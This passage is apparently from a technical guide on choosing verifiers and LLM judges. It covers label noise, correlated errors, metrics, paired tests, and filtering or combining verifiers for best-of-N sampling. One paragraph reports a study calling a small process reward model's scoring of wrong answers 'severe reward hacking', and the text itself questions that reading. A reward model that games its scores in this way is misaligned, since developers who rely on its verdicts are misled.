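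A stronger model can label far more answers than people can. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used the majority vote of three large models to label the verdicts of smaller judges. The danger is that a candidate makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the labels. Suppose the labels for a set of yes-or-no judgements are wrong on 10% of items:

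- Verifier X makes all of the same mistakes and is also wrong on another 5% of items. Its true accuracy is 85%, but it agrees with 95% of the labels.
- Verifier Y has a true accuracy of 90%, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. It agrees with only 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

The test would put the worse verifier 13 points ahead. X is an extreme case, but language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. When Kim and colleagues graded the other models against one model's answers, the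 scores were too high for weaker models, especially those from the same company, and too low for stronger ones.

Using labels from a different model family than the candidates reduces this problem, but people still need to audit the labels. They should check a random sample, because checking only the items where a candidate disagrees with the label would miss shared mistakes. If they check 200 labels and find 10 errors, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 9%. With that much label error, a two-point gap between candidates means little unless people also check the items that produced it.

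Simple baselines can show what the labels measure. In one of the sets that Rao and Callison-Burch used, giving every item the same rating matched 60% of the human labels, more than any of the three general-purpose language models they tested. In another, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer reached 68%, and no judge did significantly better. If a candidate verifier can't beat such a rule, its score is not evidence that it can judge the task.

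### Finding the best settings for each candidate

Changing the prompt can affect a judge's accuracy more than changing the model. When Frick and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 with the judging prompts of two popular benchmarks, its average accuracy was 68% with the first and 59% with the second. GPT-4o mini scored 63% and 56%, so with the first prompt it was more accurate than Claude 3.5 with the second.

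Trying many settings doesn't have to be expensive. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched 4,480 judge configurations. These combined seven open models with 80 prompts and four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), and used either one or both answer orders. The search had three rounds:

1. All 4,480 configurations judged 400 pairs of answers that people had already compared.
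2. The best 1,200 configurations, counting both accuracy and cost, judged 1,200 pairs.
3. The best 400 judged 3,548 pairs.

The search took about 4.7 million judgements, compared with 15.9 million for running every configuration on all 3,548 pairs. Salinas and colleagues put its cost at around $2,000. They estimate that the usual procedure, in which each judge ranks a whole set of chat models, would have cost around $2 million for the same configurations.

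The output format mattered almost as much as the choice of model, and the best format was a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers. Judging the answers in both orders and averaging the results also helped, while higher temperatures made judges worse. Including an example in the prompt helped large models but hurt small ones. The tuned judge with fewer than 10 billion parameters agreed with people 45% of the time, and the one with up to 72 billion did so 49% of the time. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time, because ties were a third option, and always picking the longer answer reached 42%. On a different test set, the small tuned judge and GPT-4 both scored 67%, while the medium judge scored 78% and the large one 76%.

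Some of these findings may not carry over to newer models. Asking for an explanation made judges less accurate in this search, but none of the seven models had been specially trained in reasoning. The order of the output may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues got the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings by asking for the verdict before the critique. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) adds three options worth trying: a finer score scale, several evaluations of the same answer, and separate scores for separate criteria.

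Each candidate should get the same number of attempts to find a good prompt, and the final comparison should use items that weren't used in that search. On 400 items, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 2.5 points. If 100 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about six points better than it really was. The inflation is smaller when all settings are tested on the same items, but it still favours whichever candidate had more attempts. Salinas and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their chosen judges on 3,000 pairs they hadn't used in the search.

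Judges that compare two answers should be tested on every pair in both orders. Feng and colleagues checked 1,120 pairs and found that swapping the answers led to inconsistent verdicts 25% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. If scores are averaged over both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer gets 50%, the same as chance. With a single order, it could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how often the better answer came first. Reward models don't have this problem because they score each answer separately.

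If the final system will use only one order to save money, the test should also report accuracy with a single random order. Verdicts that a program can't read should count as errors, because they would be useless in training too.

### Matching the score to the use

The table shows the main scores and when each is useful.

| Score | Definition | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in which the verifier ranks the better answer higher | Training on pairs, as in online DPO |
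| Best-of-k accuracy | Share of groups of k answers in which the verifier's top choice is correct | Best-of-N selection, with k equal to N |
| True positive rate | Share of correct answers that the verifier accepts | When rejecting good answers is costly |
| True negative rate | Share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects | When accepting bad answers is costly |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the true positive and true negative rates | Pass-or-fail verdicts, when both errors matter equally |
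| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one | Graded scores, before choosing a threshold |
| Tie rate | Share of answer pairs for the same prompt that get equal scores | GRPO, alongside a measure of accuracy |
| Share of groups with all scores equal | Share of prompts for which every sampled answer gets the same score | GRPO, alongside a measure of accuracy |

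Pairwise and best-of-k accuracy are versions of the same measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines ranking accuracy for one better answer and K worse ones, and counts a success when the better answer gets the highest score. Pairwise accuracy is the case with K = 1. In a best-of-N system, a group can contain several correct answers or none, so drawing groups at random from the policy's answers is better.

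Best-of-k accuracy also depends on how good the policy is. If the policy is right 30% of the time, a random choice among eight answers is also right 30% of the time. A perfect verifier succeeds whenever at least one of the eight is correct, which happens 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% of the time if the answers are independent. A verifier that reaches 60% has therefore gained 30 of the 64 available percentage points, just under half. This fraction is worth computing for several values of k. On programming tasks, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models' choices became less accurate as k grew, because a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score.

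Plain accuracy can be misleading when most answers belong to one class. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 answers, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless answers. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B is more accurate, at 89.5% against 84.7%, but a judge that never flagged anything would beat both with 91.7%. Balanced accuracy is 81% for A, 75% for B, and 50% for the judge that flags nothing.

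There is also a mathematical argument for balanced accuracy when the aim is to compare policies. If a share x of a policy's answers really break the rule, a judge will flag a share

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x),

where TPR is the true positive rate (here, the share of violations caught) and FPR is the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged. If x is higher by Δx for another policy, the flagged share rises by (TPR − FPR) × Δx. The factor TPR − FPR is called Youden's J and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For judge A it is 0.61 and for judge B 0.49, so a true difference of 10 points between two policies would appear as 6.1 points with A and 4.9 with B. But if every flagged answer goes to a human reviewer, B's shorter list of false alarms may be worth more than A's extra catches. In such cases, the two rates should stay separate.

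The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it summarises how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. For reward models, this area should come from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A reward model can score every answer to one prompt high and every answer to another low, and pooling those answers would make it look worse than it is. Frick and colleagues therefore rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1. Within a single prompt, the area equals the pairwise accuracy over all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, with ties counting half.

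Zhang and colleagues also count ties, because none of these accuracy measures directly shows whether a verifier gives GRPO enough to learn from. Suppose a judge gives eight answers six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Eight answers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and the six equal scores form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. The mean score is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, so GRPO would give each of the first six answers an advantage of +0.47, the seventh −0.28 and the last −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the last answer but not which of the first six is best. Because this group still produces some learning signal, it does not count towards the share of groups with all scores equal.

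When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, the tie rate fell in all eight settings, but accuracy did not consistently improve. A low tie rate does not by itself show that a verifier is good, since random numbers would almost never tie. Some ties are also correct, as when two answers give the same right result. Comparing the verifier's tie rate with that of the labels is useful where the labels are detailed enough.

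### Comparing candidates on the same items

Two verifiers that judge the same items can be compared much more precisely than their separate scores suggest. Suppose verifier A is right on 82% of 1,000 items and verifier B on 79%. If the scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 1000 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 1000) = 0.0177.

The gap of 0.03 is then about 1.7 standard errors, and two equally good verifiers would show a gap at least this large about one time in eleven.

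Many test items are easy for both verifiers or hard for both. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, A and B are both right or both wrong on 870, which don't affect the gap between their scores. Only A is right on 80 of the other 130, and only B is right on 50. If A and B were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any of those 130 items, and the standard error of the difference would be √(80 + 50) = 11.4 items. The actual difference is 30 items, or about 2.6 standard errors. A difference at least that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

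The same reasoning gives a rule for the size of the test. If exactly one of the two verifiers is right on a share d of items, and the true gap in accuracy is g, the number of items needed is about

n = 8d / g².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. In the example, d is 0.13 and g is 0.03, so the test needs about 1,160 items. Treating the scores as separate samples would raise the number to about 2,800. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed.

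When verifiers give yes-or-no verdicts or choose between two answers, most of these items don't need labels. If two verifiers give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the label can't change the gap between them. A developer can run both candidates on unlabelled items and label only those on which they disagree, which the table assumes is 13% of items.

| True gap in accuracy | Items to run | Items to label |
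|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 420 | 54 |
| 3 points | 1,160 | 150 |
| 2 points | 2,600 | 340 |
| 1 point | 10,400 | 1,350 |

This shortcut shows which candidate is better but not whether either is good enough, so the developer should also label a random sample of perhaps 200 items.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, but 32 answers to the same prompt are not. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts accounts for this dependence. It draws as many prompts as the original test had, at random with replacement, recomputes the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with 10,000 resamples, keeping all the criteria for one answer together.

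With many candidates, some gaps will look significant by luck. The Holm correction sorts the p-values of m comparisons and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. The paired comparison above has a p-value of about 0.009, which would not pass if it were the smallest of ten, because the threshold would be 0.005.

A gap that isn't significant does not show that two candidates are equal. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of verdicts and writes no text, with three general-purpose language models on nine sets of items. Of the 27 comparisons, eight were significant before correction, four in each direction, and four remained significant after it. In another eight, the data were precise enough to place the true gap within five points of zero. The remaining 11 were inconclusive. The language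 models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev in these runs, so a developer who can accept a five-point loss should check whether the interval for the gap rules out a larger one. If the interval is too wide to tell, more labels or a short trial training run can settle the choice.

Comparing candidates item by item also needs less data than checking how well each one ranks whole models. With 6,500 judgements, Salinas and colleagues measured 48% agreement with people for a 32B judge and 50% for a 72B judge, with standard errors of 0.6 points. They also had each judge rank 26 models, using a similar number of judgements. The rank correlation with the human ordering was 0.90 for the 32B judge and 0.88 for the 72B judge, but the standard errors of 0.05 and 0.07 were far too large to tell the judges apart.

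### Ranking candidates with few or no labels

Agreement among judges can reveal their accuracy without any labels, provided that their mistakes are independent. The idea goes back to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the reliability of annotators from their disagreements. Take three judges that give yes-or-no verdicts and are each as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones. If judges 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

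2 × agreement₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, where a₁ is judge 1's accuracy. Assuming the judges are better than chance, judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

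Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, apply a similar idea to judges that compare answers from different models. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the qualities of the two models and γₖ is the judge's discrimination. A judge with a high γ usually picks the better model even when the difference is small, while one with γ near zero picks almost at random. The method finds the values of s and γ that make the observed verdicts most likely. Judges whose verdicts fit the common ranking get a high γ, and their verdicts then count for more in that ranking.

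Among eight judges tested, the two that Xu and colleagues had chosen in advance as high-quality got the highest values, 3.5 and 2.9. Qwen2.5-7B got 1.4, and the 70B DeepSeek-R1-Distill got 0.05. If two models were one point apart in quality, the best judge would pick the better one 97% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 81% and the 70B judge 51%. The method's ranking of 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally.

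This is good evidence for the ranking of the chatbots but weaker evidence for the ranking of the judges. As Xu and colleagues point out, γ measures how well a judge fits the common ranking, which may not be correct. The method also favors judges that can tell strong models from weak ones. A verifier used in training has to compare answers from a single policy, so it would be safer to treat individual answers as the items and have the judges compare each one several times.

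Consistency checks don't need other judges. Feng and colleagues measure the share of pairs for which a judge's verdict is inconsistent when the answers swap places. A judge's preferences can also be circular, as when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so they also measure the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the preferences to fit a single ranking.

With six answers per question, both measures require the judge to compare 15 pairs, each in two orders. The full set of 650 questions therefore takes 19,500 judgements, which cost less than $7 with a cheap model. Across 13 judges, the first measure had a rank correlation of 0.89 with error rates on labelled questions from RewardBench 2. When one model wrote all six answers, Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on 39% of pairs, a lower rate than GPT-5's chat model, so size doesn't reliably predict consistency either.

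The correlation is high, but consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass both checks perfectly. The 13 judges also ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among a few similar candidates. These checks are best for discarding bad candidates before paying for labels.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem for methods based on agreement. In the earlier example with three judges, judge 1 might be 90% accurate, while judges 2 and 3 come from the same family and are each 70% accurate. Because judges 2 and 3 make mostly the same mistakes, they agree with each other on 95% of items, but each agrees with judge 1 on only 66%. The formula then estimates accuracy at 67% for judge 1 and 97% for the other two, which reverses the ranking, because it treats the agreement between judges 2 and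 3 as evidence that both are right. Testing on more items would make this wrong result look more certain.

Even judges with very different designs can share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria and found that the three language models had given the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of the errors. Some of these may not be real errors, because in most cases with several human raters, the raters had disagreed. But the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets with graded criteria.

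Adding judges therefore helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was worth only about two independent ones. To measure this, the study compared the accuracy of the panel's majority vote with that of simulated judges who had the same error rates but voted independently, given the correct label and the item's difficulty.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the links between judges, so that two judges with a common weakness don't count as independent evidence. This can reduce the distortion, but agreement patterns alone can't show whether a large group of similar judges is right. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out which combinations of accuracies are logically possible given the judges' answers, without making assumptions about independence. For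 example, if two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 30% of items, at least one is wrong on each of those items. Their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. Such a bound can prove that something is wrong with a pair of judges, but it can't show which one is at fault or detect mistakes they share.

A small number of labels resolves much of this uncertainty. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that when labels are scarce, using them to calibrate a whole panel of judges usually works better than using them to pick the most accurate few. That advice suits occasional evaluations more than training, where every extra judge must score millions of answers. A developer who needs a single verifier can use consistency checks to shorten the list, then label the items where the remaining candidates disagree, along with a random sample. The random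 sample is essential because only it can reveal mistakes that all the candidates share.

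## Choosing a verifier to filter or pick among sampled answers

Static accuracy best predicts results when a verifier only selects among answers a policy has already written, because the policy can't learn to exploit the verifier's errors. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results. But two verifiers with the same static accuracy can give quite different results, because accepting a wrong answer does more damage here than rejecting a correct one.

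### The accuracy of the answers a verifier keeps

Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, its pass rate. Of all its answers, a share p × TPR is correct and accepted, where TPR is the verifier's true positive rate. A share (1 − p) × (1 − TNR) is wrong but accepted, where TNR is the true negative rate. The accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps is

retained accuracy = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)].

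At a pass rate of 0.3, two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy of 0.75 can differ in retained accuracy, the share of accepted answers that are correct. A lenient verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones has a retained accuracy of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.28), or 49%. A strict verifier that accepts 70% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones has a retained accuracy of 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14), or 60%.

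Filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by TPR / (1 − TNR). This factor is 2.25 for the lenient verifier and 3.5 for the strict one. It doesn't depend on p, so the strict verifier leaves a more accurate pool at every pass rate.

Lu and colleagues define the verifier gain as the retained accuracy minus the pass rate. It is 19 points for the lenient verifier and 30 for the strict one. They tested this measure on 144 policy-verifier pairs, sampling answers to each problem until the verifier accepted one, up to a limit of ten. The predicted gains correlated with the actual ones, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. A developer can estimate the gain from a single round of verdicts on labelled answers.

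The strict verifier has a drawback when there are few answers to choose from, because it may reject them all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system returns a correct answer if it samples N answers and picks at random among the accepted ones:

success = retained accuracy × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ],

where s is the share of answers the verifier accepts. This counts a prompt with no accepted answer as a failure. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, derive a similar formula for robots that have to act anyway, so that the system picks at random if the verifier rejects everything. The table applies both approaches to the two verifiers at a pass rate of 0.3.

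| Answers sampled | Lenient, no answer if all rejected (%) | Strict, no answer if all rejected (%) | Lenient, random answer if all rejected (%) | Strict, random answer if all rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 39.2 | 34.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 47.1 | 49.3 | 47.4 | 51.8 |
| 8 | 49.0 | 58.1 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
| 16 | 49.1 | 59.9 | 49.1 | 60.0 |

If the system gives no answer when the verifier rejects everything, the lenient verifier is better for up to three samples. If the system picks at random instead, the two verifiers tie at two samples and the strict one is better from three. They tie because their balanced accuracy is equal. With two answers, the verifier only matters when one is right and the other wrong, and its chance of picking the right one equals its balanced accuracy. With more answers, TPR / (1 − TNR) is a better guide to which verifier to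 choose.

Iyengar found the same pattern when using a language model to verify a coding agent's patches for 492 real software issues. With one attempt per issue, discarding patches that the verifier scored below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was to skip the verifier for one attempt, use a lenient threshold for two, and use a stricter one for four or more.

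These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and using the average pass rate can give badly wrong results. Llama 3 8B solves 27% of a 128-problem sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Computing success for each prompt and then averaging is safer.

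### What a verifier's error rates depend on

The two rates also depend on the problems and the policy. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 14 open models from 2B to 72B and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks, which contained 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each model wrote 64 answers per problem, and every model, acting as a verifier, judged eight of those 64 without a reference answer. Half of the eight were correct where possible. The study measured a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of the 15 models.

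The true positive rate rose steadily as problems became easier, while the true negative rate showed no clear trend. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a verifier that gets a hard problem wrong is likely to reject a correct answer. In a question about moving coloured balls between two bags, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected a 3B model's correct answer of 1/3. Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's reasoning, and it found such mistakes in 39% of the false rejections on hard problems.

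A verifier's true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, depended mostly on which model generated the answers, because stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models more often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic errors or fail to give a final answer, while a strong model's wrong answer is more likely to follow consistently from one early mistake.

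Models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers, but the relation was close to linear only on problems of medium difficulty, where the correlation was above 0.9. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they checked answers almost equally well. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. Solving ability is therefore a poor way to choose a verifier when the target problems are very easy or very hard for the candidates.

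Filtering helps weaker policies more because they make more obvious errors. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Across all problems, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of models.

### Choosing between a small and a large verifier

To choose between two verifiers, Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the balanced accuracy of each on a validation set and using the smaller verifier unless the gap in accuracy is large.

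Zhou and colleagues tested this rule with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, using half of the problems for validation and half for testing. On the hardest problems, the validation gap between the two models was small, so the rule favored the 7B model. Answers filtered by GPT-4o were only slightly more accurate on the test half, so choosing the 7B model gave up little accuracy and saved most of the verification compute. On somewhat easier but still hard problems, GPT-4o had a clear lead in validation and brought a much larger improvement on the test half. The rule favored GPT-4o there, which required more compute. Zhou and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters per token, and therefore about 14 times as much compute per token as the 7B model, but its real size is not public.

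The rule sets no threshold for what counts as a small gap, and balanced accuracy can hide a difference like the one between the lenient and strict verifiers. Comparing retained accuracy at the policy's real pass rate avoids the problem with balanced accuracy, needs no extra labels, and shows whether either verifier is worth using. When the policy was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B performed similarly, partly because neither improved accuracy by more than about 10 points.

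The models in this study are now old, but newer tests support its finding about strong policies. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the study with Qwen3-235B and found the same pattern. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before their verdicts also had more trouble with strong policies' errors, though they caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that language models rating answers had more difficulty recognising wrong ones from Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4 than from three weaker models of 7B to 8B.

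Iyengar found a similar effect for unit tests. The share of wrong programs that passed a basic set of tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between ability and false acceptances was 0.97. Recalibrating reward models may solve much of the problem for them. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each policy, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did.

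The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so the size of the effect for current models is uncertain. A developer should remeasure a verifier's error rates and reset any threshold whenever the policy changes.

### What happens as the number of answers grows

Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but the verifier still has to pick it out. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that as the number of samples grew, the accuracy of majority voting and reward models did not rise as fast as the share of problems with at least one correct sample. In Iyengar's analysis of the same data, Llama 3 8B eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of the MATH problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

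As more answers are sampled, success with a yes-or-no verifier levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct. With a verifier that gives scores, best-of-N increasingly picks from the very top of the score range, so success depends on how many of the highest-scoring answers are correct. That is why accuracy fell with more samples for many of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested on programming tasks.

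*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared how reward models of three sizes performed as the number of sampled answers increased. A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than only the whole, and the study used the lowest step score as the answer's score. The 1B, 3B and 8B models were all based on Llama 3 and trained on the same data. They selected among answers from a 7B maths model, and the results are averages over five runs.

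| Answers sampled | MATH-500, 1B (%) | MATH-500, 3B (%) | MATH-500, 8B (%) | GSM8K, 1B (%) | GSM8K, 3B (%) | GSM8K, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| 4 | 32.3 | 35.6 | 34.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| 16 | 37.0 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 88.9 |
| 64 | 36.3 | 41.9 | 41.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 89.5 |

On MATH-500, the 1B model's results peaked at 16 samples, while the larger models kept improving. Zhang and colleagues describe this as severe reward hacking, with the 1B model giving high scores to wrong answers. But the drop from 37.0% to 36.3% is within the variation between runs, so there is stronger evidence that the 1B model stopped improving than that it got worse. The 3B model did as well as the 8B model on MATH-500 but clearly worse on GSM8K. The models differ in starting point as well as size, because the 1B and 3B models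 started from chat versions and the 8B model from a base version.

Even with an 8B verifier, sampling more answers can add little accuracy if the policy is strong. When Zhang and colleagues used one to select answers from a model that already solved 66.2% of MATH-500, accuracy rose to 69.1% with four samples but only to 70.4% with 64. The verifier had been trained on a weaker model's solutions.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the more samples a prompt needed before the verifier accepted one, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 50% of the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, 95% of the accepted answers will be correct, but if only 1% of the samples are correct, that share falls to 15%. A prompt that needs dozens of attempts is probably one the model rarely answers correctly, so limiting the number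 of attempts can prevent many errors.

That limit should be lower when errors are more harmful. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), the expected value of further attempts peaked after very few samples. When the penalty for a wrong answer was ten times the reward for a correct one, the best choice for almost all models was not to sample at all.

### Combining several weak verifiers

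Instead of using a larger verifier, a developer can combine several smaller ones. If the lenient and strict verifiers make independent errors, both accept 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of correct answers but only 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of wrong ones. At a pass rate of 0.3, 77% of the answers that both accept are correct, compared with 60% for the strict verifier alone. However, only about a quarter of all answers pass both verifiers, so the system needs more samples.

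Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, developed a method called Weaver that weights such votes by each verifier's reliability. It works in four steps:

1. Convert every verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes and discard uninformative verifiers.
2. Estimate the overall share of correct answers from a few labelled questions.
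3. Estimate each verifier's error rates from how often pairs of verifiers agree, assuming that their errors are independent.
4. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and return the most probable one.

One study combined 33 open reward models and judges of up to 72B parameters to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows average accuracy over MATH-500 and three sets of knowledge and science questions.

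| Selection method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 72.2 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 72.7 |
| Plain average of ten top reward models | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 87.7 |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9 |

The plain average did worse than the single top-ranked reward model, so the weighting matters more than the number of verifiers. Weaver also worked with small models. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B and no verifier larger than 8B, it reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for a majority vote.

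Weaver's results may not carry over to every task. Iyengar applied its published scores to answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, choosing by these scores gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for judges. On a broad set of graduate-level science questions from GPQA, the rate was about 43%, lower than with a single call to one judge (46% to 49%). Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of these questions. They also tried separate weights for easy and hard questions, but grouped the questions by the observed share of correct answers, which a developer without labels wouldn't know.

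Shared errors limit what any combination of judges can achieve. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of using one call, made almost no difference on MATH-500. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it added 1.2 points with four sampled answers and 4.8 points with 64.

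Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400M-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined scores. The model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less compute for verification. They trained it on 80% of the questions from a task and tested it on the rest, so it can replace Weaver on a task it was trained for, but not in general.

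### Using a verifier from another model family

A verifier from a different family than the policy is often a better choice than a larger one from the same family. Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, those of different-sized models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Gains were largest across families and smallest when a model checked itself. Within a family, larger verifiers were more accurate overall but often accepted more of the wrong answers.

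Models seem to favour solutions that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to theirs. Another reason for the small gains may be that modern reasoning models already check their work. Qwen3 wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 did so in 1% to 2%.

Some of the advantage of verifying across families may arise because weaker models' errors are easier to catch. Qwen3 was among the strongest families in the study, so the answers it checked from other families often came from weaker models. A developer should therefore test a candidate verifier from another family on the actual policy's answers.

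Verification helped most with maths, Sudoku and logic problems, and less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

### When to pay for a larger verifier and when for more samples

The success formula shows where extra money would help. With eight samples, the lenient verifier's success rate is 49.0%, so more samples would barely help because its limit is 49.1%. Switching to the strict verifier would add nine points. With four samples, the strict verifier's success rate is 49.3% and its limit is 60%, so doubling the number of samples is worth the money.

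Generating and scoring an answer takes compute roughly proportional to the combined size of the policy and the verifier, ignoring differences in hardware efficiency. With the 7B policy, that is 15 units per answer for the 8B process reward model and 10 for the 3B one. The 8B model was clearly worth the extra compute per answer on GSM8K, where it reached 86.0% with four samples (60 units), while the 3B model reached only 85.4% with 64 samples (640 units). On MATH-500, the 8B model used 50% more compute for the same number of samples and brought no measurable benefit.

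A large model can also be more economical as a verifier than as the policy. On the 181 maths problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o 95.2%, while Qwen3-4B's answers were 95.4% correct after GPT-4o filtered them. GPT-4o generated 193 tokens per check and 482 per solution. Using it as the verifier saves money if the system stops at the first accepted answer, but checking all 64 samples would cost far more than having GPT-4o solve the problem once.

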